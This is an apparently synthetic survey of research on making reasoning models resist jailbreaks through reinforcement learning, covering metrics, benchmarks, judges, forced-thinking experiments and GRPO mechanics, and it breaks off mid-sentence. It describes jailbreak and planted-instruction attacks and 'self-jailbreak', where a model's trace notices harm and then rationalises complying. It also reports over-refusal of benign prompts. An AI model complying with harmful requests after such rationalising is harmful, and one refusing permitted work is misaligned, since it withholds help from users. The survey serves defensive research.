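# Reinforcement learning as a defence of reasoning models against adversarial prompts

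## Reasoning models, adversarial prompts and safety training

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Developers also train these models to withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for building weapons or committing fraud. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is a prompt written to get that help anyway. Reinforcement learning is one way to make a model harder to trick. The model generates its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

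### How a trace leads to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Reasoning models work the same way, producing the reasoning trace and the answer in a single run, separated only by a marker in the text.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a reasoning model. A template instructed its precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to give its reasoning before its answer. Training then rewarded the model for following that format and for reaching the correct final answer, mostly in mathematics, coding and science. During training, the reasoning traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.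 This kind of reward builds strong reasoning, but it does not depend on what the trace contains, so it gives the model no incentive to keep the trace harmless.

Every token of the answer depends on the trace, so the trace's content affects whether the answer is safe. *RAPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, models the trace as a chain of concepts and safety judgements that serve as context for the answer, much as worked examples in a prompt would. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 usually refused a request when its trace included a judgement that the request was unsafe, and that it answered when the trace had no such judgement. Some adversarial prompts worked because the trace contained no assessment of harm, or because a disguise led to a wrong judgement. In other cases, the trace identified the danger but continued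 with the request anyway.

A reasoning trace can also contain harmful material when the final answer is a refusal. Zhou and colleagues had the same judge assess traces and answers separately. On one set of adversarial prompts, the judge rated 33.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers safe, but only 18.9% of its traces. On a broader set of harmful requests, the gap was much narrower, at 51.6% against 48.5%. In the worst cases, the model set out methods that would help with the harmful request, stated near the end of the trace that it should not help, and then refused. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can still read those methods in the trace, because the company has published the model's parameters.

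Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found the reverse mismatch in some responses, where the trace ends with the conclusion that the model should refuse but the answer contains the harmful content. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a rate that counts every response whose trace and answer get opposite safety verdicts. The paper calls such responses deceptive, but the rate measures only disagreement, not intent.

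### Two errors and two rates

A model can go wrong by helping a user who asks how to kill a person, or by refusing one who asks how to kill a Python process. The contrast comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Killing a Python process means stopping a running program, so the question about it is a benign prompt, meaning a request that deserves a helpful answer even though its wording sounds dangerous.

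The attack success rate measures the first error. It is the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where the *x*ᵢ are *N* prompts that aim at some harmful behaviour *y*, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response, and *c* equals 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The over-refusal rate is the corresponding figure for the second error, the share of benign prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. On the two questions above, a model that answers everything has an attack success rate of 100% and an over-refusal rate of zero, and a model that refuses everything has the reverse.

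Röttger and colleagues found the second error, refusing safe prompts, to be common in Meta's Llama 2 chat model. With its original system prompt, the model refused 38% of their safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part, so the over-refusal rate depends considerably on whether partial refusals count. They attribute the refusals to the model having become too sensitive to particular words, regardless of what the sentence meant.

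A model's rate of compliance with harmful prompts means little without its rate of refusal on benign ones, and vice versa. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on general instructions plus harmful prompts paired with refusals. The model complied with only 0.2% of adversarial harmful prompts, but it also refused 54.4% of benign prompts written in the same convoluted style. When the training data also included benign prompts with helpful answers, the model complied with 1.7% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.6% of the benign ones.

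The attack success rate also depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, before any extra safety training, on 50 harmful questions. It complied with 4% of them in their original form, and with 92% when an attacking program repeatedly rewrote each question based on the model's replies.

### The tests that recur

Studies of these defences draw repeatedly on six collections of prompts.

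- HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, and a standard procedure for comparing attacks and defences.
- For StrongREJECT, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 prompts that the major providers' models refuse, with a score for how useful a response would be to the attacker.
- WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, has 262,000 prompts with responses, in four types (direct or adversarial, harmful or benign), and separate test sets of 2,000 adversarial harmful and 250 adversarial benign prompts.
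- XSTest sets 250 safe prompts against 200 unsafe ones with similar wording.
- AttaQ, which Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, built at IBM, consists of harmful questions from human testers, from language models and from a list of crimes.
- AIR-Bench covers 314 risk categories with 5,694 prompts; Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, took the categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies.

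AIR-Bench reports the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and AttaQ reports a harmlessness score, so higher scores on both indicate safer behaviour. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for testing models in isolation with single messages, which misses problems that arise over a longer conversation.

### Who judges the responses

Three of XSTest's authors labelled its responses by hand. Most studies have too many responses for that and use a judge, which is a classifier or language model that labels each response as harmful, safe, refusing or complying.

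Judges differ in what they count as success for the attacker. HarmBench's judge for most behaviours is a Llama 2 13B model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose. A response counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked, even if, say, the resulting code is wrong. This keeps the model's willingness apart from its skill. StrongREJECT measures both together. A language model with a scoring guide (Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini), or a smaller model that learned from its labels, rates each response as

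$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A long, willing answer with nothing usable in it scores close to zero here, yet it could pass as a successful attack on HarmBench.

The choice of judge can greatly change a result. Souly and colleagues hired five people to label 1,361 responses and compared their ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crudest method, a search for stock refusal phrases, overrated harm by 0.48 on average. The HarmBench judge was off by 0.013 and the StrongREJECT guide by 0.012. Souly and colleagues also made StrongREJECT, but the rival HarmBench judge did about as well on this measure, which makes their finding about phrase-matching easier to trust. Phrase-matching overrated harm partly because jailbreaks that got past a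 model's safety training also tended to make its answers worse, so responses without a refusal were often unhelpful.

Zeng and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, separate instructions for each risk category. Its agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For AttaQ, Kour and colleagues used a reward model, which scores responses for use in training, from the open-source project OpenAssistant. It scores each answer together with its question, because the same street address is harmless if it is given for a restaurant but may be harmful if it is given for a chief executive.

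For a reasoning model, it also matters which text the judge sees. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, gave the judge only the text after the reasoning trace, or the whole output if the closing marker was missing. Under that rule, a harmful trace followed by a polite refusal counts as a successful defence. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when measured by phrase-matching, and they fixed it at 512. A reasoning model may still be writing its trace at that point.

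Judging traces is harder than judging answers. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models, which are classifiers that filter unsafe text. Fourteen of them did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on traces. The largest version of Qwen3Guard scored 83.6 out of 100 on answers and 75.7 on traces, on a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* names Qwen3Guard as a judge for both traces and answers, so some of the disagreements the paper counts are probably the judge's mistakes.

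### What each kind of training learns from

Safety training changes a model's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training methods differ mainly in what the model learns from.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good responses, often from a stronger model, and raises the probability of the text in those responses. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the update gives every token in the examples the same weight. Any judgement of quality happens beforehand, when someone chooses the examples.

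Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with a fixed set of pairs, without training a separate reward model.

Online reinforcement learning trains a model using scores on its own attempts. It needs prompts and a way to score responses, but no pre-written responses. For each prompt, the current version of the model, called the policy, produces several rollouts, each a complete response with a reasoning trace and an answer. A reward model or a fixed rule scores the rollouts, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many versions add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. Researchers call this training on-policy because the responses come from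 the model being trained. It overlaps with preference optimization, since iterative forms of DPO have the model generate new pairs during training.

Kim and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same lightly trained starting model and the same prompts for both. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected eight traces and answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, while for reinforcement learning the model generated its own eight rollouts. A model gets low scores for the particular mistakes it is inclined to make only when it trains on its own rollouts. However, it can also learn to refuse everything, because refusals earn high scores on harmful prompts.

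### From chat models to reasoning models

Reward-based safety training began with human feedback. People compared pairs of responses, developers trained a reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Wang and colleagues cite Christiano et al. (2017) as an early source, and Ouyang et al. (2022) and Bai et al. (2022) as papers that applied the method to assistants. Constitutional AI, also from 2022, replaced human judgements of harmlessness with AI feedback. These methods taught chat models to refuse, but as *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) observes, work on content safety concentrated on the final output and treated the reasoning as a black box.

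Reasoning models were rewarded mainly for answers that a program can check, and safety training was added as a further stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training process that ends with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo and colleagues rated the resulting model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They acknowledged that jailbreaks could still draw out dangerous plans, which the model's reasoning ability made more workable. OpenAI had meanwhile introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy, but had not disclosed details of its reinforcement learning. In 2025, Kim and colleagues published an open recipe that applies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek had used for mathematics, to harmful and benign prompts. GRPO compares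 the rollouts for a prompt with one another.

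## What longer or forced thinking does to safety

Anyone who runs an open reasoning model can skip its reasoning trace, cut it short, prolong it or write its first sentences. Forced thinking is the general name for these settings. Safety training has to work under all of them, because a model that refuses a harmful request after its usual amount of thinking may comply after more or less.

Researchers disagree about which thinking settings are dangerous. Early results from 2025 suggested that either removing the reasoning trace or lengthening it could make a model safer. In later measurements, newer models gave harmful answers more often with thinking on than with it off. The most detailed experiments suggest that the trace often has little influence on whether the model refuses.

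### Three settings from early 2025

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, tested six R1 models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The experiment compared each model's default behaviour with three settings:

- ZeroThink inserts an empty trace, so the model goes straight to its answer.
- LessThink inserts one sentence as the whole trace, to the effect that the model can answer without much thought.
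- MoreThink blocks the marker that ends the trace and can add a word such as "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. It stops after ten blocked endings or 10,000 tokens of thinking.

All three settings raised the share of safe responses for every model. These are the results for three of the six:

| Model | Harmful prompts | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 7B | StrongREJECT | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
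| R1 7B | WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1 32B | StrongREJECT | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| R1 32B | WildJailbreak | 57.2% | 98.8% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| R1 70B | StrongREJECT | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1 70B | WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

MoreThink helped a good deal on StrongREJECT, where the requests are direct. On the adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the models between 7B and 32B gave only four to eight more safe responses out of 250 with it, which could easily be chance.

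Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model without a real trace cannot write unsafe reasoning that leads to an unsafe answer, and that it falls back on an instinctive awareness of safety. MoreThink's success surprised them, and they hypothesize that a long trace gives the model a chance to reflect on reasoning that was heading towards harm.

Part of ZeroThink's measured advantage arises because their judge, Llama-Guard, assessed the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace cannot contain anything harmful. When they had it assess the two parts separately on StrongREJECT, 41.1% of the R1 models' responses were safe in both parts, and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. Deleting every trace without changing the answers would therefore have raised the safe share to about 63.5%. ZeroThink raised it to 95% or more for all six models, so it must have made the answers safer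 too.

The experiment used only harmful prompts, so some of the gain may be over-refusal. ZeroThink also gives up the benefits of reasoning, and MoreThink takes a lot of compute. The models were early ones that DeepSeek had built to imitate R1's reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that converting the Llama model into the 70B reasoning model had made it less safe. Their results mainly describe how the first open reasoning models behaved.

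### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, which allows a cleaner comparison than forcing an empty trace on a model that always thinks. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them in both modes on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, using Llama-Guard-3-8B to count harmful answers. Switching thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model. This moved the 32B model from the safest of the three to marginally the least safe.

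*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports a similar result on AttaQ, where Qwen3-8B's harmlessness score was clearly lower with thinking on. In the deception category, for example, it scored 0.71 with thinking and 0.90 without.

They also compared an R1 model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. The R1 model scored 0.35 on deception and the chat model 0.91. This gap is larger, but it is weaker evidence about thinking because the two models differ in more than the presence of a trace. DeepSeek built the R1 model from a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and not from the chat model.

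To find the cause, Mao and colleagues used a language model to check whether each reasoning trace had identified the risk in the request. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the trace identified the risk, but later reasoning overrode that judgement. They call this pattern self-jailbreak, and for DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. In 57% to 59% of these cases, depending on the model, the reasoning was that a warning would be enough to make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, the model reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance by assuming that the user was a student.

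This pattern fits the higher rate of harmful answers with thinking on, but it does not show that the reasoning caused them. A model that would have given a harmful answer anyway could write the same justification first.

### Whether the trace changes the decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, examined that possibility in four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts from two difficult test sets, WildJailbreak and FORTRESS, and 2,885 benign prompts that tend to provoke refusals. Four guard models, which saw only the final answer, voted on whether each response was a refusal.

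Ri and colleagues first measured how early the outcome becomes predictable. For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, from which it derives the next token. The researchers took this list at the first token of the trace and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether the eventual answer would be a refusal. On prompts held back from training, the probe gave a random refusal a higher refusal score than a random compliance 84% to 95% of the time. Its yes-or-no predictions were 76% to 88% accurate, with refusals and compliances weighted equally. A similar probe given only the first word of the trace did little better than chance in most cases. The outcome became much more predictable as the model finished processing the prompt, before it had written any reasoning.

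The trace can still be useful despite the early signal. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that there is nothing to weigh. The prediction also fails in roughly one case in eight, or one in four for the least predictable model, which leaves room for the thinking to matter.

Their next experiment fixed the opening of the trace and measured how much the outcome could still vary. For each prompt they sampled eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they then sampled eight final responses. Their measure of disagreement is

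$$V(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,4\,q_{m,B}\,(1 - q_{m,B})\,\big]$$

where *B* is the fraction of the trace kept, *m* is one of the sampled traces, and *q* is the share of the eight responses that refuse. If all eight agree, the term in brackets is 0. If one of the eight differs, it is 0.44, and an even split gives 1. Responses that depended on a coin flip would average 0.875. All four models were below 0.2 with only the first fifth of the trace fixed, and the value fell further as more of the trace was kept. Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking mostly completes a course set early on.

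The opening of a reasoning trace strongly influences what follows, even when the model did not write it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that R1 models could usually recognise an irrelevant line of reasoning as unhelpful, but tended to continue it when the researchers inserted it into the models' own traces.

Ri and colleagues then sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same verdict, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. Where verdicts changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. No model improved on both harmful and benign prompts. Thinking made Qwen3-8B less safe, as Mao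 and colleagues also found, but Ri and colleagues show that it also made the model less prone to refuse harmless requests.

Many traces appear to switch between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. To test whether these switches affect the final response, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one switch. For each switch, the researchers cut the trace before and after it and sampled 100 final responses from each point.

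Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches did not change the refusal rate by a statistically significant amount. About three quarters of all switches happened when at least 95% of the responses already went the same way. The switches that had an effect almost always moved the responses in the direction the words suggested, so reasoning of this kind can change the decision, though it rarely does.

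In self-jailbreak, the trace contains a warning that the request is dangerous, then an excuse for complying, and a harmful answer follows. These results suggest that in many such cases the model was probably already likely to comply when the warning appeared. If so, training that only adds more safety language to the trace could leave the answer unchanged. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 usually refused when its trace described a request as unsafe, but that description may not have caused the refusal, because an early leaning towards refusal could have produced both.

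In an appendix to the paper, Ri and colleagues varied the length of thinking. In some runs they cut traces short and forced an answer, and in others they blocked the end marker so that the model had to continue past its natural stopping point. Most of the models complied more with both harmful and benign prompts when more of the natural trace was kept. GPT-OSS-20B again did the opposite, giving fewer harmful answers and refusing more benign prompts. Thinking past the natural stopping point changed little for any of the models. The trace therefore mainly changes how willing the model is to answer, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

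All four models are small by 2026 standards, and the largest has about 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues found a similar early signal in Qwen3-32B, but they did not test models near the size of the leading commercial ones.

### OpenAI's results and two replies

More thinking looked considerably more useful in OpenAI's own tests. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the computation that o1-preview and o1-mini spent while responding, known as inference compute. For these models, more inference compute means more reasoning. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks they tested.

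Many of the tests did not involve harmful requests. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite text an attacker had planted to make it give a different number. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. The attacks' success rate in these tests mostly fell towards zero as compute grew. In a few cases it rose at first, apparently because a model with very little compute could not follow the attacker's pattern either.

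Results on harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 prompts from StrongREJECT and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of responses to each prompt. These averages improved almost steadily with more compute. But when an attacking program rewrote the prompts, with up to 25 attempts and feedback after each failure, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute.

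Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The program often removed the sign of bad intent from a request, and answering what remained might not break OpenAI's policy, even if the StrongREJECT grader counted the answer as harmful. They say a safe response requires four things: the model can separate instructions from other text, a safety specification exists, the model knows that specification, and the model can apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim that more compute helps only with the last of these, so extra reasoning cannot settle a question that the specification leaves open.

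They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of compute, without knowing which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between showed no trend, averaging 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, and each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. These results suggest that more thinking helps modestly.

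The same paper describes an attack that exploits this dependence on compute by getting the model to reason less. The attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor could detect it, because whoever runs the model can see when a trace is unusually short.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models, with trace limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. More thinking again helped against planted instructions. QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, resisted about 35% of them at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. More thinking made hardly any difference on SORRY-Bench, a set of plainly harmful requests, where Qwen3-8B refused around 70% at every length.

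The result changed when Wu and colleagues judged the traces instead of the answers. Safety on the harmful requests then fell by 20% to 40% as the traces grew. They give a simple probabilistic argument for expecting this. Suppose that each token has a probability of at least *p* of introducing harmful content, whatever came before it. The probability that a trace of *L* tokens contains some harmful content is then

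$$P(L) \ge 1 - (1-p)^L$$

With *p* at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and about 80% for one of 16,000. The assumption is strong, because a trace that has settled on refusal may continue for a long time with almost no risk. Some of the decline also comes from the measure itself, since adding text can add harmful content but never remove it.

The decline still matters in practice for open models, because users can read their reasoning traces. Hiding the traces gives only partial protection. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

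### Why the findings conflict

The studies differ in their models, in the text they judged and in their prompts:

| Source | Models | Text judged | Harmful prompts | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | R1 models, 1.5B to 70B | Trace and answer together | StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak | Safest with no trace, but prolonging the trace also helped |
| Zaremba and colleagues | o1-preview, o1-mini | Answer | StrongREJECT, with several kinds of attack | Safer against known jailbreaks, no clear gain on ambiguous requests |
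| Wu and colleagues | 12 open models | Answer and trace, separately | SORRY-Bench | Answers unchanged, traces less safe |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | Answer | WildJailbreak | More harmful answers |
| Ri and colleagues | Four open models, 7B to 20B | Answer | WildJailbreak, FORTRESS | Three models more compliant, one more cautious |

The results conflict partly because some studies judge the trace and others judge the answer. Wu and colleagues got two different results from the same models by changing only the text they judged. This can't explain the whole conflict, because Mao and colleagues found a clear effect of thinking when judging answers alone.

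Measured failure rates also depend on what the judge counts as a failure. Mao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with thinking on gave harmful answers to 41.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts, while Ri and colleagues found that it complied with 85.7% of them. The first figure counts answers with harmful content and the second counts answers that do not refuse, so a harmless reply that avoids the request without refusing raises only the second. The difference between the two figures is several times larger than the effect of thinking that Mao and colleagues measured for this model. The results can therefore be used to compare thinking modes within a study, but not to compare absolute rates across studies.

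The difficulty of the prompts can hide or exaggerate the effect of longer thinking. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the prompts in AdvBench, an older set of direct harmful requests, 30.1% of those in StrongREJECT and 91.2% of those in FORTRESS. A model that already refuses nearly everything has little room to improve. On the hardest prompts, the model has to recognise a harmful request that has been disguised. MoreThink raised the 32B R1 model's share of safe responses by 26 percentage points on StrongREJECT but by less than 2 on WildJailbreak. Longer thinking seems to help most when a request is plainly harmful but the model would otherwise fail to act on that. This may be why Ri and colleagues, who used only difficult prompts, saw no benefit from lengthening the reasoning trace.

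Training is probably the most important difference. In the experiments of Ri and colleagues, the three models that complied more often when thinking was on came from different developers. The one that refused more often came from OpenAI, whose o1 models had also benefited from longer reasoning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment training, which is based on a written safety policy, could explain why its models lean towards caution, although neither paper tests this. GPT-OSS-20B was also overcautious with benign prompts, refusing 44.9% of them in its normal thinking mode, compared with 6.0% for Qwen3-8B.

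*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tests the role of training more directly. It hypothesizes that inference compute improves robustness more when the components of an attack are closer to the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning and other simple ways of using compute greatly increased robustness, but only in models that were already fairly robust, and model size did not explain the difference. If the same holds for harmful requests to reasoning models, training on adversarial prompts would teach refusals directly and also increase how much robustness the model gains from longer thinking.

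## How a reward changes the model's policy

A reward is a single number assigned to a finished response, and training has to use that number to change the probability of every token the model might write. GRPO does this by comparing the rollouts for the same prompt. The comparison takes little compute, but it provides no information when the model answers a harmful prompt in the same unsafe way every time.

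### One GRPO update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems. At the start of an update, the current policy generates a group of *G* rollouts for a prompt *q*. DeepSeek used 64 per question, while TARS, the safety recipe from Kim and colleagues, uses eight. Each rollout *i* then gets a reward *r*ᵢ.

The next step converts rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage measures how much better it scored than the others in its group:

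$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for a harmful prompt. Two are safe and get a reward of 1, and six are unsafe and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each unsafe one about −0.58. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the rarer outcome gets an advantage that is larger in magnitude. A single safe rollout among eight would have an advantage of +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that groups with only a few successes can come from the hardest prompts, and that those successes provide a strong training signal.

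Finally, the update adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$$\ell_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_i \min(\rho_{i,t},\ 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_i \ge 0 \\ \hat{A}_i \max(\rho_{i,t},\ 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

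$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid q,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid q,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout *i*. The ratio *ρ* compares the probability of token *t* under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The objective increases when *ρ* rises for a token with a positive advantage or falls for a token with a negative one. The limits 1 + *ε* and 1 − *ε*, known as the clip, limit this increase. With *ε* at 0.2, a common setting, the objective stops growing once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more probable than before, or a token with a negative advantage is 20% less probable. The clip has an effect only when a training run takes several steps on the same batch of rollouts. It had none in DeepSeek's run, which took one step per batch, because the two policies were still identical when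 each step was computed.

The KL penalty *D*ₖₗ measures the distance from the reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

The penalty is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave it a weight *β* of 0.04. On benign prompts, the penalty helps the model stay useful. On harmful prompts, it pulls the model back towards its behaviour before safety training, which may have been to comply.

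The objective gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether the token belongs to the reasoning trace or the answer. If the judge scores only the answer, a rollout with a harmful trace and a refusal can get a high reward, and the update then makes the harmful trace more likely too. The objective also averages over the length *n*ᵢ of each rollout, so each token in a long harmful trace has less weight in the update than each token in a short one.

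### Three related algorithms

GRPO derives from PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward, and measures advantages against that prediction instead of a group average. Like GRPO, *REINFORCE++* (2025), by Hu, Liu and colleagues, does without this second model, but it normalises rewards over the whole batch of prompts. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a version of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, raises the upper clip limit, gives every token equal weight and drops the KL penalty. RECAP, a method for teaching models to recover from unsafe reasoning, builds on DAPO.

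### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts in the example were unsafe, every reward would be 0, so the mean and every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. Eight safe rollouts would also make every advantage 0, but the model has little left to learn on that prompt. All-unsafe groups matter more, because they occur on the prompts where the model most needs to change.

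The probability of a useful group depends on how often the model already responds safely. Let *p* be the probability that one rollout is safe, and assume that the rollouts are independent. All *G* are safe with probability *p*ᴳ and all are unsafe with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ, which leaves

$$P_{\mathrm{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

as the chance of a mixed group.

| Probability of a safe rollout | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
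|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

Larger groups help when safe rollouts are uncommon, but they multiply the cost of sampling and do little when safe rollouts are very rare.

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this formula to explain a failure they call advantage collapse. They trained Qwen3 and R1 models on harmful prompts with a reward of 0 or 1, and in half of the groups, all eight rollouts were unsafe. This is plausible given Ri and colleagues' finding that the decision to refuse or comply was often predictable before the trace began. If that decision is largely settled in advance, all eight rollouts will tend to reach it, even if their traces differ.

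Mathematics training has the same problem. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports complete collapse in 28% to 45% of training batches across five model sizes. In the 245 training configurations, the early collapse rate accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Ordinary loss and accuracy curves did not reveal the collapse.

Several remedies for uniform groups that come from mathematics suit safety training badly. DAPO's filter keeps sampling until a batch contains only mixed groups, which saves computation but removes the harmful prompts that the model always answers. He et al. add made-up reward values to a uniform group before normalising, so that eight wrong answers all get negative advantages. This raised accuracy in mathematics by four to six percentage points. Normalising over the batch, as in REINFORCE++, can have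 a similar effect, because eight zero rewards fall below the average of a batch that contains successes. One variant of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group's own mean first, which makes the advantages in a uniform group zero again.

A negative advantage makes the sampled answers less likely but does not determine which answers become more likely instead. The model could shift probability to a refusal or to a differently worded harmful answer. Chen and colleagues tested three other methods for repairing weak advantages on Qwen3-8B. All three had higher average safety errors (16.09% to 16.54%) than plain GRPO (15.52%).

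A reward with many possible values avoids exact ties, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group add up to

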